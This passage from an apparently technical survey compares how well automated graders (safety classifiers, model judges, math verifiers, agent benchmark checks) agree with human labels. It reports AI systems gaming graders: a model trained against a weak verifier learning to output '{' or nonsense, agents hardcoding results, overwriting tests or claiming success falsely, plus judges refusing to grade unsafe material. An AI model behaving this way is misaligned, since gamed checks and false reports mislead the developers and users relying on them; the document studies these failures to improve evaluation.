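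| Perspective API | ready-made classifier | 0.011 | 45 s |
| MD-Judge | ready-made classifier | 0.360 | 26 s |
| Llama-Guard-2 8B | ready-made classifier | 0.390 | 13 s |
| HarmBench classifier | ready-made classifier | 0.525 | 16 s |
| WildGuard | ready-made classifier | 0.606 | 13 s |
| BERT, fine-tuned | classifier trained on SORRY-Bench labels | 0.746 | 4 s |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | classifier trained on SORRY-Bench labels | 0.810 | 11 s |
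| Llama-3-8B | small model judge | 0.390 | 12 s |
| Mistral-7B | small model judge | 0.539 | 18 s |
| Llama-3-70B | large model judge | 0.715 | 100 s |
| GPT-4o | large model judge | 0.789 | 260 s |

Llama-Guard-2 was barely better than keywords, and MD-Judge was slightly worse. The most likely reason is that their developers had trained them for a different task. A safety classifier usually estimates whether a text is harmful under its developer's policy, while SORRY-Bench measures whether the model did what the instruction requested. Several of the 44 topics are kinds of advice that a developer may or may not want to allow. For example, most of the tested models gave legal advice when asked. SORRY-Bench counts this as fulfillment, but a classifier trained to detect dangerous text would not be expected to flag a sensible answer about a lease.

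Perspective, a commercial moderation tool that scores text for toxicity, is a poor fit for a related reason. Mu points out that a model can use toxic language without answering the request, or give a harmful answer in neutral language.

The fine-tuned graders support this explanation. BERT is much older and smaller than the ready-made Llama and Mistral classifiers, yet it agreed with people more often than any of them after training on 2,640 labels for the right question. Training raised Mistral-7B's kappa from 0.539 to 0.810, slightly above GPT-4o's, and the trained model took about a twentieth as long as GPT-4o.

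These two results are probably better than a developer should expect on new requests. The training and test answers came from the same 440 instructions. Unlike the ready-made classifiers, the fine-tuned graders had been trained on labeled answers to every instruction in the test and had learned the standard this team of labelers used.

Spending more time or money on a judge did not reliably improve its agreement with human labels. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before its verdict, the time per pass rose from 260 to 1,200 seconds and kappa, a measure of that agreement, fell from 0.789 to 0.749. Labeled examples in the prompt raised kappa only from 0.789 to 0.796. Xie and colleagues estimated that a pass with GPT-4o takes up to 20 minutes and costs up to $3, or about 0.7 cents per answer.

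Kappa treats misses and false alarms alike, which limits its use for choosing a grader to catch failures. Two graders with a kappa of 0.4 could have very different recalls, so comparing them by kappa does not show which would miss more harmful answers.

### Judges that refuse to grade

Some judges in SORRY-Bench agreed with human labels less than chance would predict. Llama-3-8B had a kappa of −0.508 when asked to reason first, and the chat version of Gemma-7B had −0.545 when given labeled examples. These models declined to give a verdict because the prompt contained an unsafe instruction, not because they misunderstood the answers, and Xie and colleagues counted each missing verdict as a disagreement with people. The version of Gemma-7B without the safety training reached 0.639 with labeled examples.

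A missing verdict can do more harm in practice than in a benchmark. If the testing software counts anything other than "unsafe" as a pass, it will pass any unsafe response that the judge refuses to grade. The judge is most likely to refuse when the material is extreme, so the failures missed this way would be among the most serious.

Researchers have handled the problem in different ways. Mu used a judge with its safety training removed. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *MUSE*, a platform for testing models that accept text, images, audio and video. They sought backup verdicts when a content filter blocked their judge, GPT-5.2. Of 6,900 multi-turn runs, 38 still had no verdict, and they excluded these and reported them separately.

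People then read 30 answers that the filter had kept from the judge, and all were real refusals or empty responses. This is reassuring for that judge, but with a sample this small, the rule of three implies that up to about 10% of the blocked answers could still have been failures. Wang and colleagues also caution that the excluded runs were concentrated in the most extreme categories of harm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers frequently suspended accounts for submitting harmful requests to commercial models for judgment, which was one of two reasons the study left those models out. A team that depends on a hosted judge for safety tests therefore risks losing access to it partway through a run.

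### The HarmBench classifier on familiar data

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reported recall and precision separately, which shows more clearly what each grader would miss. The test used 596 answers from the set HarmBench's developers built to validate their classifier. Three people had labeled each answer, and Gao used the majority label. The table gives Gao's recall and precision figures and the number of errors they imply.

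| Grader | Recall | Precision | Failures missed, of 270 | False alarms, of 326 acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.835 | 7 | 52 |
| Phi-3.5-mini as judge | 0.648 | 0.810 | 95 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.174 | 0.940 | 223 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 0.059 | 0.889 | 254 | 2 |

The Qwen judges' precision looks respectable because they flagged so few answers. Qwen2.5-3B flagged 18 of 596 answers and was right about 16 of them. Its accuracy was 57%, compared with 55% for a grader that flagged nothing. A team using Qwen2.5-7B would have to grade more than five times as many outputs as a team using the HarmBench classifier to expect the same number of correct flags.

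Three features of the test favored the classifier. The data came from its own validation set, so the requests, attacks and label definitions were like those in its training data. Gao gave each judge one short, untuned prompt that required a one-word verdict, and says the wording may explain some of the low recall. The judges were small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Gao left testing frontier models as judges to future work, so the test does not show whether a dedicated classifier is better than a good judge.

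SORRY-Bench helps to separate these effects. The errors in the table above give the HarmBench classifier a kappa of about 0.80, compared with 0.525 in SORRY-Bench, which used different requests and a different definition of failure. The small judges did poorly in both tests, with calculated kappas of 0.06, 0.18 and 0.53 on Gao's data and scores between 0.39 and 0.54 for the plainly prompted small open judges in SORRY-Bench. GPT-4o, which Gao did not test, scored 0.789 in SORRY-Bench, well above the classifier. Both studies are therefore consistent with the classifier being less reliable outside the question it was built to answer, and with a judge needing to be fairly capable before a short prompt is enough.

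Mu compares graders on JailbreakQR, a set of 400 human-labeled answers that HarmBench's developers did not create. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of the answers and the StrongREJECT rubric on 89.5%. JADES, which divides a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each, agreed on 92.3%. JailbreakBench's grading prompt, which asks for one overall verdict, had the lowest F1 score (0.812, compared with 0.925 for JADES).

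Mu ran every prompt-based method with the same judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, so the differences among these methods come from how the judge was prompted. The effect was larger on JailMeter-Eva, a set of 330 answers with no outright refusals. People had labeled 73 of these answers as failures. The reported scores imply that JADES missed 6 of the 73, the StrongREJECT rubric missed 8 and the single-verdict prompt missed 18. The single-verdict prompt also raised the most false alarms, about 30 compared with 10 and 15 for the other two.

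JADES's developers also created JailbreakQR, which may have given JADES an advantage there, but it also led on JailMeter-Eva. The structured methods require more work from the judge, so they will usually cost more per answer than a single yes or no. For a developer who already pays for a judge, though, improving the question is likely to cost less than using a better model.

### Outputs unlike the validation set

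A grader's published accuracy is measured on the mix of outputs in its validation set. Schwinn and colleagues tested what happens when that mix changes. They gave 100 requests from HarmBench to four open models, both directly and with four kinds of attack. They then compared human labels with the verdicts of four graders: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

On 2,746 answers balanced between harmful and harmless, three of the four graders were right 51% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of Gao's answers but only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests. Changing the threshold did not make the graders reliable. On a common measure of how well scores separate two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, depending on the attack.

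These alarming figures come from an unusually difficult selection of outputs. People labeled only answers that a fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT grader had flagged, because reading the many obvious refusals would have used up the budget. This removed the cases that every grader gets right. Suppose a grader is right on 90% of 1,000 outputs, and 700 of them are plain refusals that it never gets wrong. The same grader is right on only 200 of the other 300, or 67%.

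Because of this selection, the human labelers never saw failures that StrongREJECT missed, so the 6,642 labels cannot be used to estimate how many there were. StrongREJECT's precision cannot be reliably calculated from them either, because the paper's counts and percentages for harmful and harmless answers contradict each other.

Part of the disagreement may again come from differences in what the labelers and the grader were asked to judge. The labelers judged whether the model intended to comply, so they could label an answer harmful even if its code would not run or its instructions would fail. Such an answer scores low on the StrongREJECT rubric. A grader trained to look for useful harm would therefore be marked wrong here even when it applied its own criterion correctly.

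The study's evidence that graders share errors is stronger. The accuracy of three of the four graders dropped to between 0.17 and 0.30 on answers that all the others got wrong. It would have stayed about the same if the graders made their mistakes independently. On several kinds of request, the four graders were nearly unanimous but disagreed with people. A developer who used agreement among graders in place of human labels would have confidently accepted those verdicts.

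Schwinn and colleagues propose restricting tests to requests that graders handle consistently. Keeping the 41 best of their 100 requests raised average accuracy to 70%. This makes comparisons between attacks more dependable, but it would be risky for finding failures, because it drops the requests on which graders are most likely to miss them.

Wang and colleagues' tests of MUSE show a similar drop in agreement from direct requests to longer attacks. On 1,175 answers to direct requests, the WildGuard classifier and the GPT-5.2 judge agreed 98.3% of the time on whether an answer complied fully, with a kappa of 0.65. On 290 answers from conversations in which an attacker kept adjusting its approach, they agreed only 62.1% of the time, and kappa fell to 0.28. Much of the disagreement was over answers that complied partially. When the team counted those as failures too, kappa on the longer attacks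 rose to 0.53.

Wang and colleagues also checked the GPT-5.2 judge against human labels on 140 answers. The judge had labeled 50 of the answers as full compliance. People agreed on 29 of those and found two more among the other 90, so the paper reports a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.94 for full compliance. But the sample deliberately included many flagged answers, which makes misses look rarer than they are. Reweighting it to match the full set of attacks gave an accuracy of 0.98 and a kappa of 0.67. Together with the precision of 0.58, these figures imply a recall of about 0.8.

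People also had trouble deciding whether an answer fully complied. When two people labeled the same 50 answers, their kappa for full compliance was 0.56, no better than the 0.61 between the judge and people on the larger sample. When the question was whether the model had given any actionable help, the kappa between the two people rose to 0.69, while the kappa between the judge and people fell to 0.57. GPT-5.2 still had room to improve as a judge on that broader question, but the human labels for full compliance were too inconsistent to show whether a better judge existed.

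The choice of judge can also change a reported failure rate. On a sample of 190 answers, GPT-4o labeled 12.1% as full compliance and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%. In all 14 cases where they disagreed about this label, GPT-4o applied it and GPT-5.2 did not. A team that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 between two versions of a chatbot could easily mistake the lower rate for an improvement in safety.

### Apologies, length and order

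Harmless framing around unchanged harmful content can flip a grader's verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) measured how much superficial features influence judges that compare two answers and choose the safer one. It tested 11 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, on 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm and sexual content, including the abuse of children. Three people had labeled each pair.

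In one test, the two answers in a pair differed only in a superficial feature, so the correct verdict was a tie. The researchers measured each judge's preference as the share of its verdicts for the altered answer minus the share for the original. When the altered answer included an apology, GPT-4 Turbo favored it by 97 percentage points, GPT-4o by 83 and GPT-4o-mini by 76. Command R Plus was almost unaffected at −2, and Command R favored the answer without the apology by 49 points. Extra length had a much smaller effect, between −25 and +8 points, and judges with a clear preference usually favored the shorter answer.

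Identical answers are rare in real comparisons, so the researchers also added each feature to all of one model's answers and measured the change in how often that model won. An apology changed the win rate by −8 to +15 points, and length changed it by at most 2 points. The order in which the judge read the two answers changed it by up to 29 points.

These numbers apply to comparisons and can't be converted directly into recall. They do suggest that some judges treat an apology as a sign of safety, as refusal-phrase lists do. Such a judge could miss the same failures as a string match, in which a model apologizes and then helps, while costing far more to run.

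The 11 judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs, but those with higher agreement were not reliably more resistant to superficial features. If most safe answers in a labeled set contain an apology, a judge can score well by favoring answers that apologize. To detect this, a developer would need test cases such as safe answers without apologies or unsafe answers with them.

Using several judges helped somewhat. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took a majority vote from a panel of three models, two of which had opposite preferences about the order of the answers. The panel was less sensitive to apologies and answer order than most single judges, and it agreed with people about as well as the best of them. But both still influenced its verdicts, and every comparison needs three model calls.

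GPT-4 Turbo also changed 5.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reran the same comparisons, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. Overall win rates moved by less than one point, so these changes matter little for an average, but they matter more when one verdict decides whether a code change passes.

### Subtler harms and other languages

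Most of the data sets above contain plainly harmful requests, such as those for instructions for violence or fraud. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared such requests with requests for advice or automated decisions in areas such as credit, visas and hiring. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, judged answers in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

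On requests about violence and other overt harms, the judges' agreement on whether an answer was safe ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows more than two raters. On the advice and decision requests, alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, so the judges agreed no more than they would by chance.

Raw agreement on these requests was high enough to look acceptable, between 74% and 79%, because most judges called nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the answers, gave every one the same safety verdict in all six languages.

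The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judges were right. If a team asks only whether an answer is "safe", the meaning of "safe" depends on the judge, and the six judges applied it differently. They agreed much more closely (alpha of about 0.9) on whether an answer to a violent request was a refusal, which is easier to tell from the text.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini's verdicts and found that it was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. It often failed to flag answers that lacked a warning, such as a confident one-sentence prediction of someone's credit score, although its instructions covered warnings. In one case it labeled the Hindi translation of an answer unsafe for lacking a warning but the English original safe, although neither had one. Judges may sometimes miss the absence of a warning, and developers can test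 for this by removing the warnings from good answers.

A narrower question seems to make judges more reliable across languages. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether each answer contained operationally useful harmful content, and told it to ignore tone. On 185 answers, its kappa with a human annotator was 0.86 overall, with 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 where the request mixed the two.

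This is the highest agreement with people in any of these studies, but it comes from one annotator and a sample that deliberately included extra unsafe answers. Agreement with another strong judge was lower, and that comparison shows that two judges can report almost the same failure rate while identifying quite different failures. On 250 answers, Claude and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers, 21 and 19, but their kappa was 0.67. Their reported agreement of 95.2% means they disagreed on 12 answers, so both flagged only 14 of the 26 answers that either flagged.

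Zhou and colleagues also ran a substring detector, which labeled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe. Claude labeled about 11% unsafe, so the detector's recall, measured against Claude's labels, was below about 9%. In the StrongREJECT study, by contrast, string matching flagged far too much. A rule that flags every output without a refusal phrase tends to raise false alarms on useless text, while a rule that searches for particular signs of harm tends to miss failures. A developer therefore needs to know what a string matcher searches for before interpreting a low failure rate.

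### Typical misses by type of grader

The table combines the measured errors with the limits that the researchers describe.

| Grader | What it typically misses | Typical false alarms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase match | Help that comes with an apology, a disclaimer or another listed phrase | Useless text, and refusals in unlisted words | At least a fifth of harmful answers missed and about 65% of harmless ones flagged, calculated from Souly and colleagues |
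| Classifier for toxic or generally harmful text | Harmful help in calm, neutral language | Toxic language that doesn't help with the request | Average error of 0.761 on harmful answers for OpenAI's 2024 moderation service in Souly and colleagues; kappa of 0.011 for Perspective in Xie and colleagues |
| Classifier for harmful compliance | Failures outside the definition or kinds of output it learned from | Weak or incomplete answers that resemble help | HarmBench classifier recall of 0.974 on its own validation set in Gao, but kappa of 0.525 in Xie and colleagues |
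| Small model judge with a short prompt | Often most failures, plus any it refuses to grade | Few in some models, because they flag so little | Recall from 0.06 to 0.65 in Gao |
| Large model judge | Missing warnings, harm spread over several turns if it sees only one, and answers that a content filter blocks | Partial help counted as full compliance | Recall of about 0.8 and precision of 0.58 for GPT-5.2, from Wang and colleagues; missed warnings in Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
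| Panel of graders | Failures that most of its members misread in the same way | Harmless answers that most members misread | Near-unanimous errors in Schwinn and colleagues; remaining effects of apology and order in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant |

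## Graders of answers and agent tasks checked against closer inspection

Calculations, database bookings and code with tests have checkable results, so grading them leaves less room for disagreement than judging whether a reply is harmful. Most graders for these tasks are short programs that cost practically nothing to run, which makes them suitable for routine checks, but they still fail some good results (false fails) and pass some bad ones (false passes). False fails waste developers' time and can rank a good model below a worse one, but anyone who investigates them will see that the result was fine. False passes are harder to catch because nobody has a reason to investigate a result that passed.

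Most studies of these graders count success as the positive, so one minus their published "recall" is the false-fail rate.

### Short answers and mathematics

Suppose the stored answer to a geometry problem is 7√2 + 14, and a model ends its solution with "the perimeter is 14 + 7√2 inches". The model is right, but an exact match fails it because the two strings differ. A rule-based verifier, a program that checks mathematical answers, avoids this error in three steps:

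1. Extraction finds the final answer in the output, usually by looking for a set phrase or for \boxed{}, a formatting command that many models put around their answers. Here it has to pick out 14 + 7√2 and drop the word "inches".
2. Parsing converts that text into an expression that an algebra program can manipulate.
3. Comparison tests whether the two expressions are equal, for example by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. The result here is zero, so the answer passes.

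An automatic grader of mathematics answers can fail when it extracts the answer, parses it, or compares it with the correct one. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes all three failures on a widely used ranking of open models, which included 1,324 hard mathematics problems. The original grader accepted an answer only if it followed the words "Final answer is", so it extracted nothing from "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars". It could not parse "100%" or most intervals and matrices, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

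Hugging Face then regraded all 3,751 models with a better verifier, Math-Verify. The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points, but scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in \boxed{}, almost tripled. The old grader must therefore have rejected more than half of the Qwen answers and nearly two thirds of the DeepSeek answers that Math-Verify accepted. The top 20 models in mathematics changed almost completely.

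Some of these rejections would be correct in another setting, such as when a second program has to read the model's answer and can't use the wrong format. More lenient rules can also accept wrong answers, such as 0.333333 when a problem asks for an exact value. The average gain does not measure how many of the newly accepted answers were wrong.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often graders rejected correct answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. They collected answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o decide whether each matched the stored answer. GPT-4o agreed closely with two people on a sample of 1,000 answers (a kappa of 0.93). The table shows how often three rule-based verifiers marked correct answers from one strong reasoning model as wrong. The last column comes from a dataset that covers subjects such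 as physics and finance.

| Verifier | Correct answers failed, mathematics | Correct answers failed, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Verl, mostly string matching | 14% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 8% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 7% | 53% |

Few of the answers that these verifiers accepted were wrong, about 1% or less in mathematics and at most about 2% in the other subjects. The paper's headline figure of 14% false fails matches the simplest verifier's rate, and the two verifiers that can parse formulas wrongly failed about half as many answers.

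The remaining errors often depend on context. In one problem the stored answer was π/4 and the model wrote 45°, which is the same angle, but the rules compared them as two different numbers. Errors can also arise because parsing the stored answer may change the expression, as the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes. Math-Verify also wrongly failed correct answers more often for stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. A verifier that worked well on an older model may therefore understate how much a newer one has improved.

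### Using a model to check the rejected answers

Huang and colleagues graded every answer with Math-Verify, then had a model review only the answers Math-Verify had rejected. A model judge can recognize equivalent answers, such as 45° and π/4. On the hardest mathematics dataset, adding a model trained for this task reduced the share of correct answers marked wrong from 12.3% to 2.4%, while the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 2.0%.

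Using a model to review only the answers that the first stage rejected keeps grading cheap. But this second stage can only turn a fail into a pass, so every error it adds is a false pass. A team that mainly wants to catch failures would need the second stage to review some passes too.

The extra model can also be easy to fool. Huang and colleagues gave several verifiers 471 problems with worthless answers, such as a lone "{", gibberish or a sentence saying the answer was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted the lone symbols 30% of the time and one kind of fake explanation 62% of the time. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B and xVerify-3B each accepted the six main kinds of worthless answer no more than about 1% of the time. xVerify-3B is much smaller and was trained to return a verdict without reasoning, like a classifier grader.

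A grader can do well on ordinary accuracy tests and still make mistakes that a model learns to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained a small verifier that scored better than its base model on labeled answers, then used its verdicts as the reward for training another model. After about 450 rounds, the second model had started answering with a single "{" or long stretches of nonsense. The verifier's scores jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. Using a grader only for testing gives models much less opportunity to exploit its mistakes, but repeatedly choosing the prompt or model version with the best score still favors outputs that do.

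The choice of verifier matters less when the answers are simple. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that using a strong model verifier in training became highly important when answers were harder to check.

### Grading agents by final state

Agents are often graded against a stored final state, much as answers are graded against a stored answer. In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the agent passes only if the database ends up matching the expected outcome. Some tasks also require certain text in the reply. This kind of check is fast, needs no API key and gives the same result every time.

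Grading an agent by the final state of the database also rewards doing nothing. When a customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, the agent should leave the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the original airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%. In another 2% of airline tasks, the grader searched the reply for text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

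The grader reads the database correctly in these cases, but an agent that looks up the ticket, applies the rule and explains the refusal leaves the database in the same state as one that ignores the customer. Running a do-nothing agent costs little and shows how much of a score an agent can get without any ability.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them graded results. They also repaired CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, while it was in development. The table gives examples from their work.

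| Benchmark | Flaw in the grading | Direction | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents could overwrite the tests | False pass | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looked for the command SLEEP in a log, whether or not it had run | False pass | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests varied the numbers but not the array shapes or memory layouts | False pass | About 31 points too high |
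| WebArena (website tasks) | Text matching ignored extra content, and a model judge accepted empty replies | False pass | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (computer use) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | False fail | 28 points too low for one agent |

The OSWorld error shows that a fixed rule can become less accurate without anyone editing it. Thirteen of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the live sites had changed their layout, addresses or functions.

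### Rules and judges on web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based graders and model judges on the same agent runs. Six experts labeled 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks for success, unintended side effects and pointless repetition. On the subset of runs that two people labeled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

When the benchmarks' own rules accepted a run, experts agreed 83.8% of the time. The agreement rate was below 70% for all 12 model judges. But the rules accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs, compared with 83.1% for the most precise judge, which used GPT-4o.

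These percentages do not directly show how many failures each grader caught, but the published success rates and precision figures are enough to calculate those counts for the three largest benchmarks.

| Grader | Failed runs it passed, of 684 | Successful runs it failed, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' rules | 29 (4%) | 120 (48%) |
| GPT-4o as judge | 102 (15%) | 47 (19%) |

The rules therefore caught about 96% of failures, compared with 85% for the judge, although they cost almost nothing to run. They caught more because they were strict. In one case, they failed an agent for naming the right national park in a full sentence instead of giving only the park's name. The rules are the better grader here for someone who wants to catch failed tasks and can tolerate false alarms.

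The strictness distorts model rankings because it affects some models more than others. Under the rules, Qwen2.5-VL ranked ahead of GPT-4o on WebArena, with a success rate of 29.5% compared with 25.6%. Experts ranked GPT-4o ahead, at 42.3% compared with 33.3%.

The judge's false passes often came from accepting the agent's claims. One customer asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge reported that the agent had bought it. In another run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Giving a judge the agent's reasoning can therefore make some failures harder to catch.

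Judges were much worse at noticing side effects, such as an unwanted extra purchase. Lù and colleagues tested a GPT-4o-mini judge with four combinations of screenshots and page text. Depending on the combination, it caught 32% to 76% of the runs that experts had marked for side effects, but only about 7% of its flags were correct, so a person would have to review about 14 flags to confirm one. A model that judges task success reasonably well may still be of little use for finding harmful side effects.

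### What transcripts added to the scores

Kapoor and colleagues examined 1,634 transcripts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, as well as the scores, using Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for behavior that a person describes. The transcripts came from the benchmarks AssistantBench, which has agents find information on the web, and SciCode and CORE-Bench, which involve scientific programming.

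The transcripts showed several kinds of false pass. On AssistantBench, agents found the stored answer in a copy of the dataset or in a paper in eight cases. On the two programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The grader could mark these outputs correct even though they were no evidence that the agent could do the task.

The most serious problem was that the official τ-bench repository includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples, some of which were actual tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the leak by analyzing logs after they had paid for the runs, and they excluded that setup from their results. A better final-state check would not have exposed the leak, because the agents did leave the database in the right state.

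Transcripts also helped explain the failures. In over 60% of failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction. In roughly 40% of failed tasks across the three benchmarks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Sometimes the instructions conflicted. AssistantBench tells agents to return nothing if they can't find an answer, while one agent setup told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader marked wrong. All these runs get the same low score, but a developer would fix them in different ways.

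Failures with the same score can also differ greatly in severity. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They point out that a web benchmark gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details.

The team checked Docent by reading a sample of the transcripts it had flagged. This measures false alarms but not misses, so there may be more of this behavior in the transcripts Docent didn't flag.

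### Successes that broke the rules

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for violations in runs that τ-bench had scored as successes. They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task. A GPT-5 judge then read the policy, the expected actions and the full transcript. It checked whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, done what it claimed, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

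| Model | Retail success rate | Retail successes with no violation | Airline success rate | Airline successes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Cao and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 27% to 78% of successful runs contained at least one violation. Counting violations also changed the ranking on retail tasks, where Mistral-Large-3 had beaten Kimi-K2-Thinking but no longer did.

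In some of these successes, the agent took actions it should not have taken. Policy-breaking actions were the most common kind of violation in GPT-5's airline successes, at 35% of the total. GPT-5 also repeatedly promised to carry out an action the customer had confirmed, then never called the tool. Mistral-Large-3 made arithmetic errors in refunds and invented flight details. A false statement to a customer doesn't change the database, so a final-state grader passes it.

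The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed violations in between 94% and 95% of them for each model, so false alarms explain little of the result. They did not give the same review to the successes that the judge had not flagged, so the true share with violations could be higher.

The percentages do not measure harm, however, because Cao and colleagues count a slightly misstated rule the same as a forbidden refund. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got perfect scores on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%). Across all 140 of the model's runs, 449 of the 723 violations were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the instructions but probably hurt nobody. A developer who wants to find dangerous violations in successful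 runs has to define severity first, or minor violations will fill the review queue.

Cao and colleagues also found that agents sometimes passed by luck. The simulated customer would confirm an action and end the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry out the action, and the unchanged database happened to match the expected one.

### Grading each step toward the goal

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) graded the process directly. The benchmark has 305 computer-use tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, most of which an agent can reach only after completing the earlier ones. For each step in a recorded run, annotators marked which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. Each task took 5 to 20 hours to annotate.

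The team then gave the same work to three sizes of GPT-5.6, with Sol the largest and Luna the smallest. The table's second column gives the share of subgoals for which the judge was right about whether the agent had completed them. The third gives an F1 score for the judge's decisions on whether each step made progress, averaged over the "yes" and "no" labels.

| Judge | Subgoal completion correct | Progress score | Cost of judging all 305 tasks |
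|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 95.6% | 94.1 | not given |
| Sol, maximum reasoning | 94.1% | 74.7 | $250 |
| Terra, maximum reasoning | 93.9% | 69.2 | $155 |
| Terra, no reasoning | 91.5% | 67.6 | $95 |
| Luna, maximum reasoning | 91.2% | 52.8 | $15 |
| Luna, no reasoning | 84.3% | 53.6 | $10 |

The best judge costs about 82 cents per task and recognizes completed subgoals almost as accurately as a second person does. Luna with maximum reasoning makes about 50% more errors but costs 5 cents per task, which makes it a good choice for routine checks on whether an agent reached its milestones.

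Sol did much worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, scoring 61.9 compared with 91.6 for people. Annotators labeled 15.3% of the cases infeasible, but Sol with maximum reasoning gave that label to only 5.1%, so it caught at most a third of them. More reasoning made this error worse, since Sol used the label 9.7% of the time with no reasoning. A developer might hope to learn from a transcript that an agent keeps trying to do something impossible.

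A single request could contain hundreds of screenshots and as much as 500 megabytes of data. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors, so Wang and colleagues could use only the GPT-5.6 models. A team that adopted this design unchanged would need an OpenAI key and permission to send OpenAI everything on the agent's screen.

The step labels showed behavior that can't be seen from the final result. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. It completed all feasible subgoals in 75.7% of tasks, compared with a score of 83.4% on the original OSWorld. The new tasks are different and longer, so the gap between the two figures is not an estimate of hidden failures.

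Subgoals also describe only what should happen. An agent could complete all of them and still delete an unrelated file, and a judge that checks only subgoals would miss the deletion. Finding harm requires a separate list of things the agent must not do, as in the policy checks on τ-bench.

### Tests and reviews of code

SWE-bench is a programming benchmark that uses unit tests to decide whether an agent's patch, or proposed change to a project's code, fixes a reported problem. An incorrect patch can still pass if the tests don't cover the part that is wrong.

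Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yu and others, which found that agents passed without a correct patch on 7.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 5.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified, a version whose tests people had checked by hand. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. When many agents have similar scores, a few false passes can change their order.

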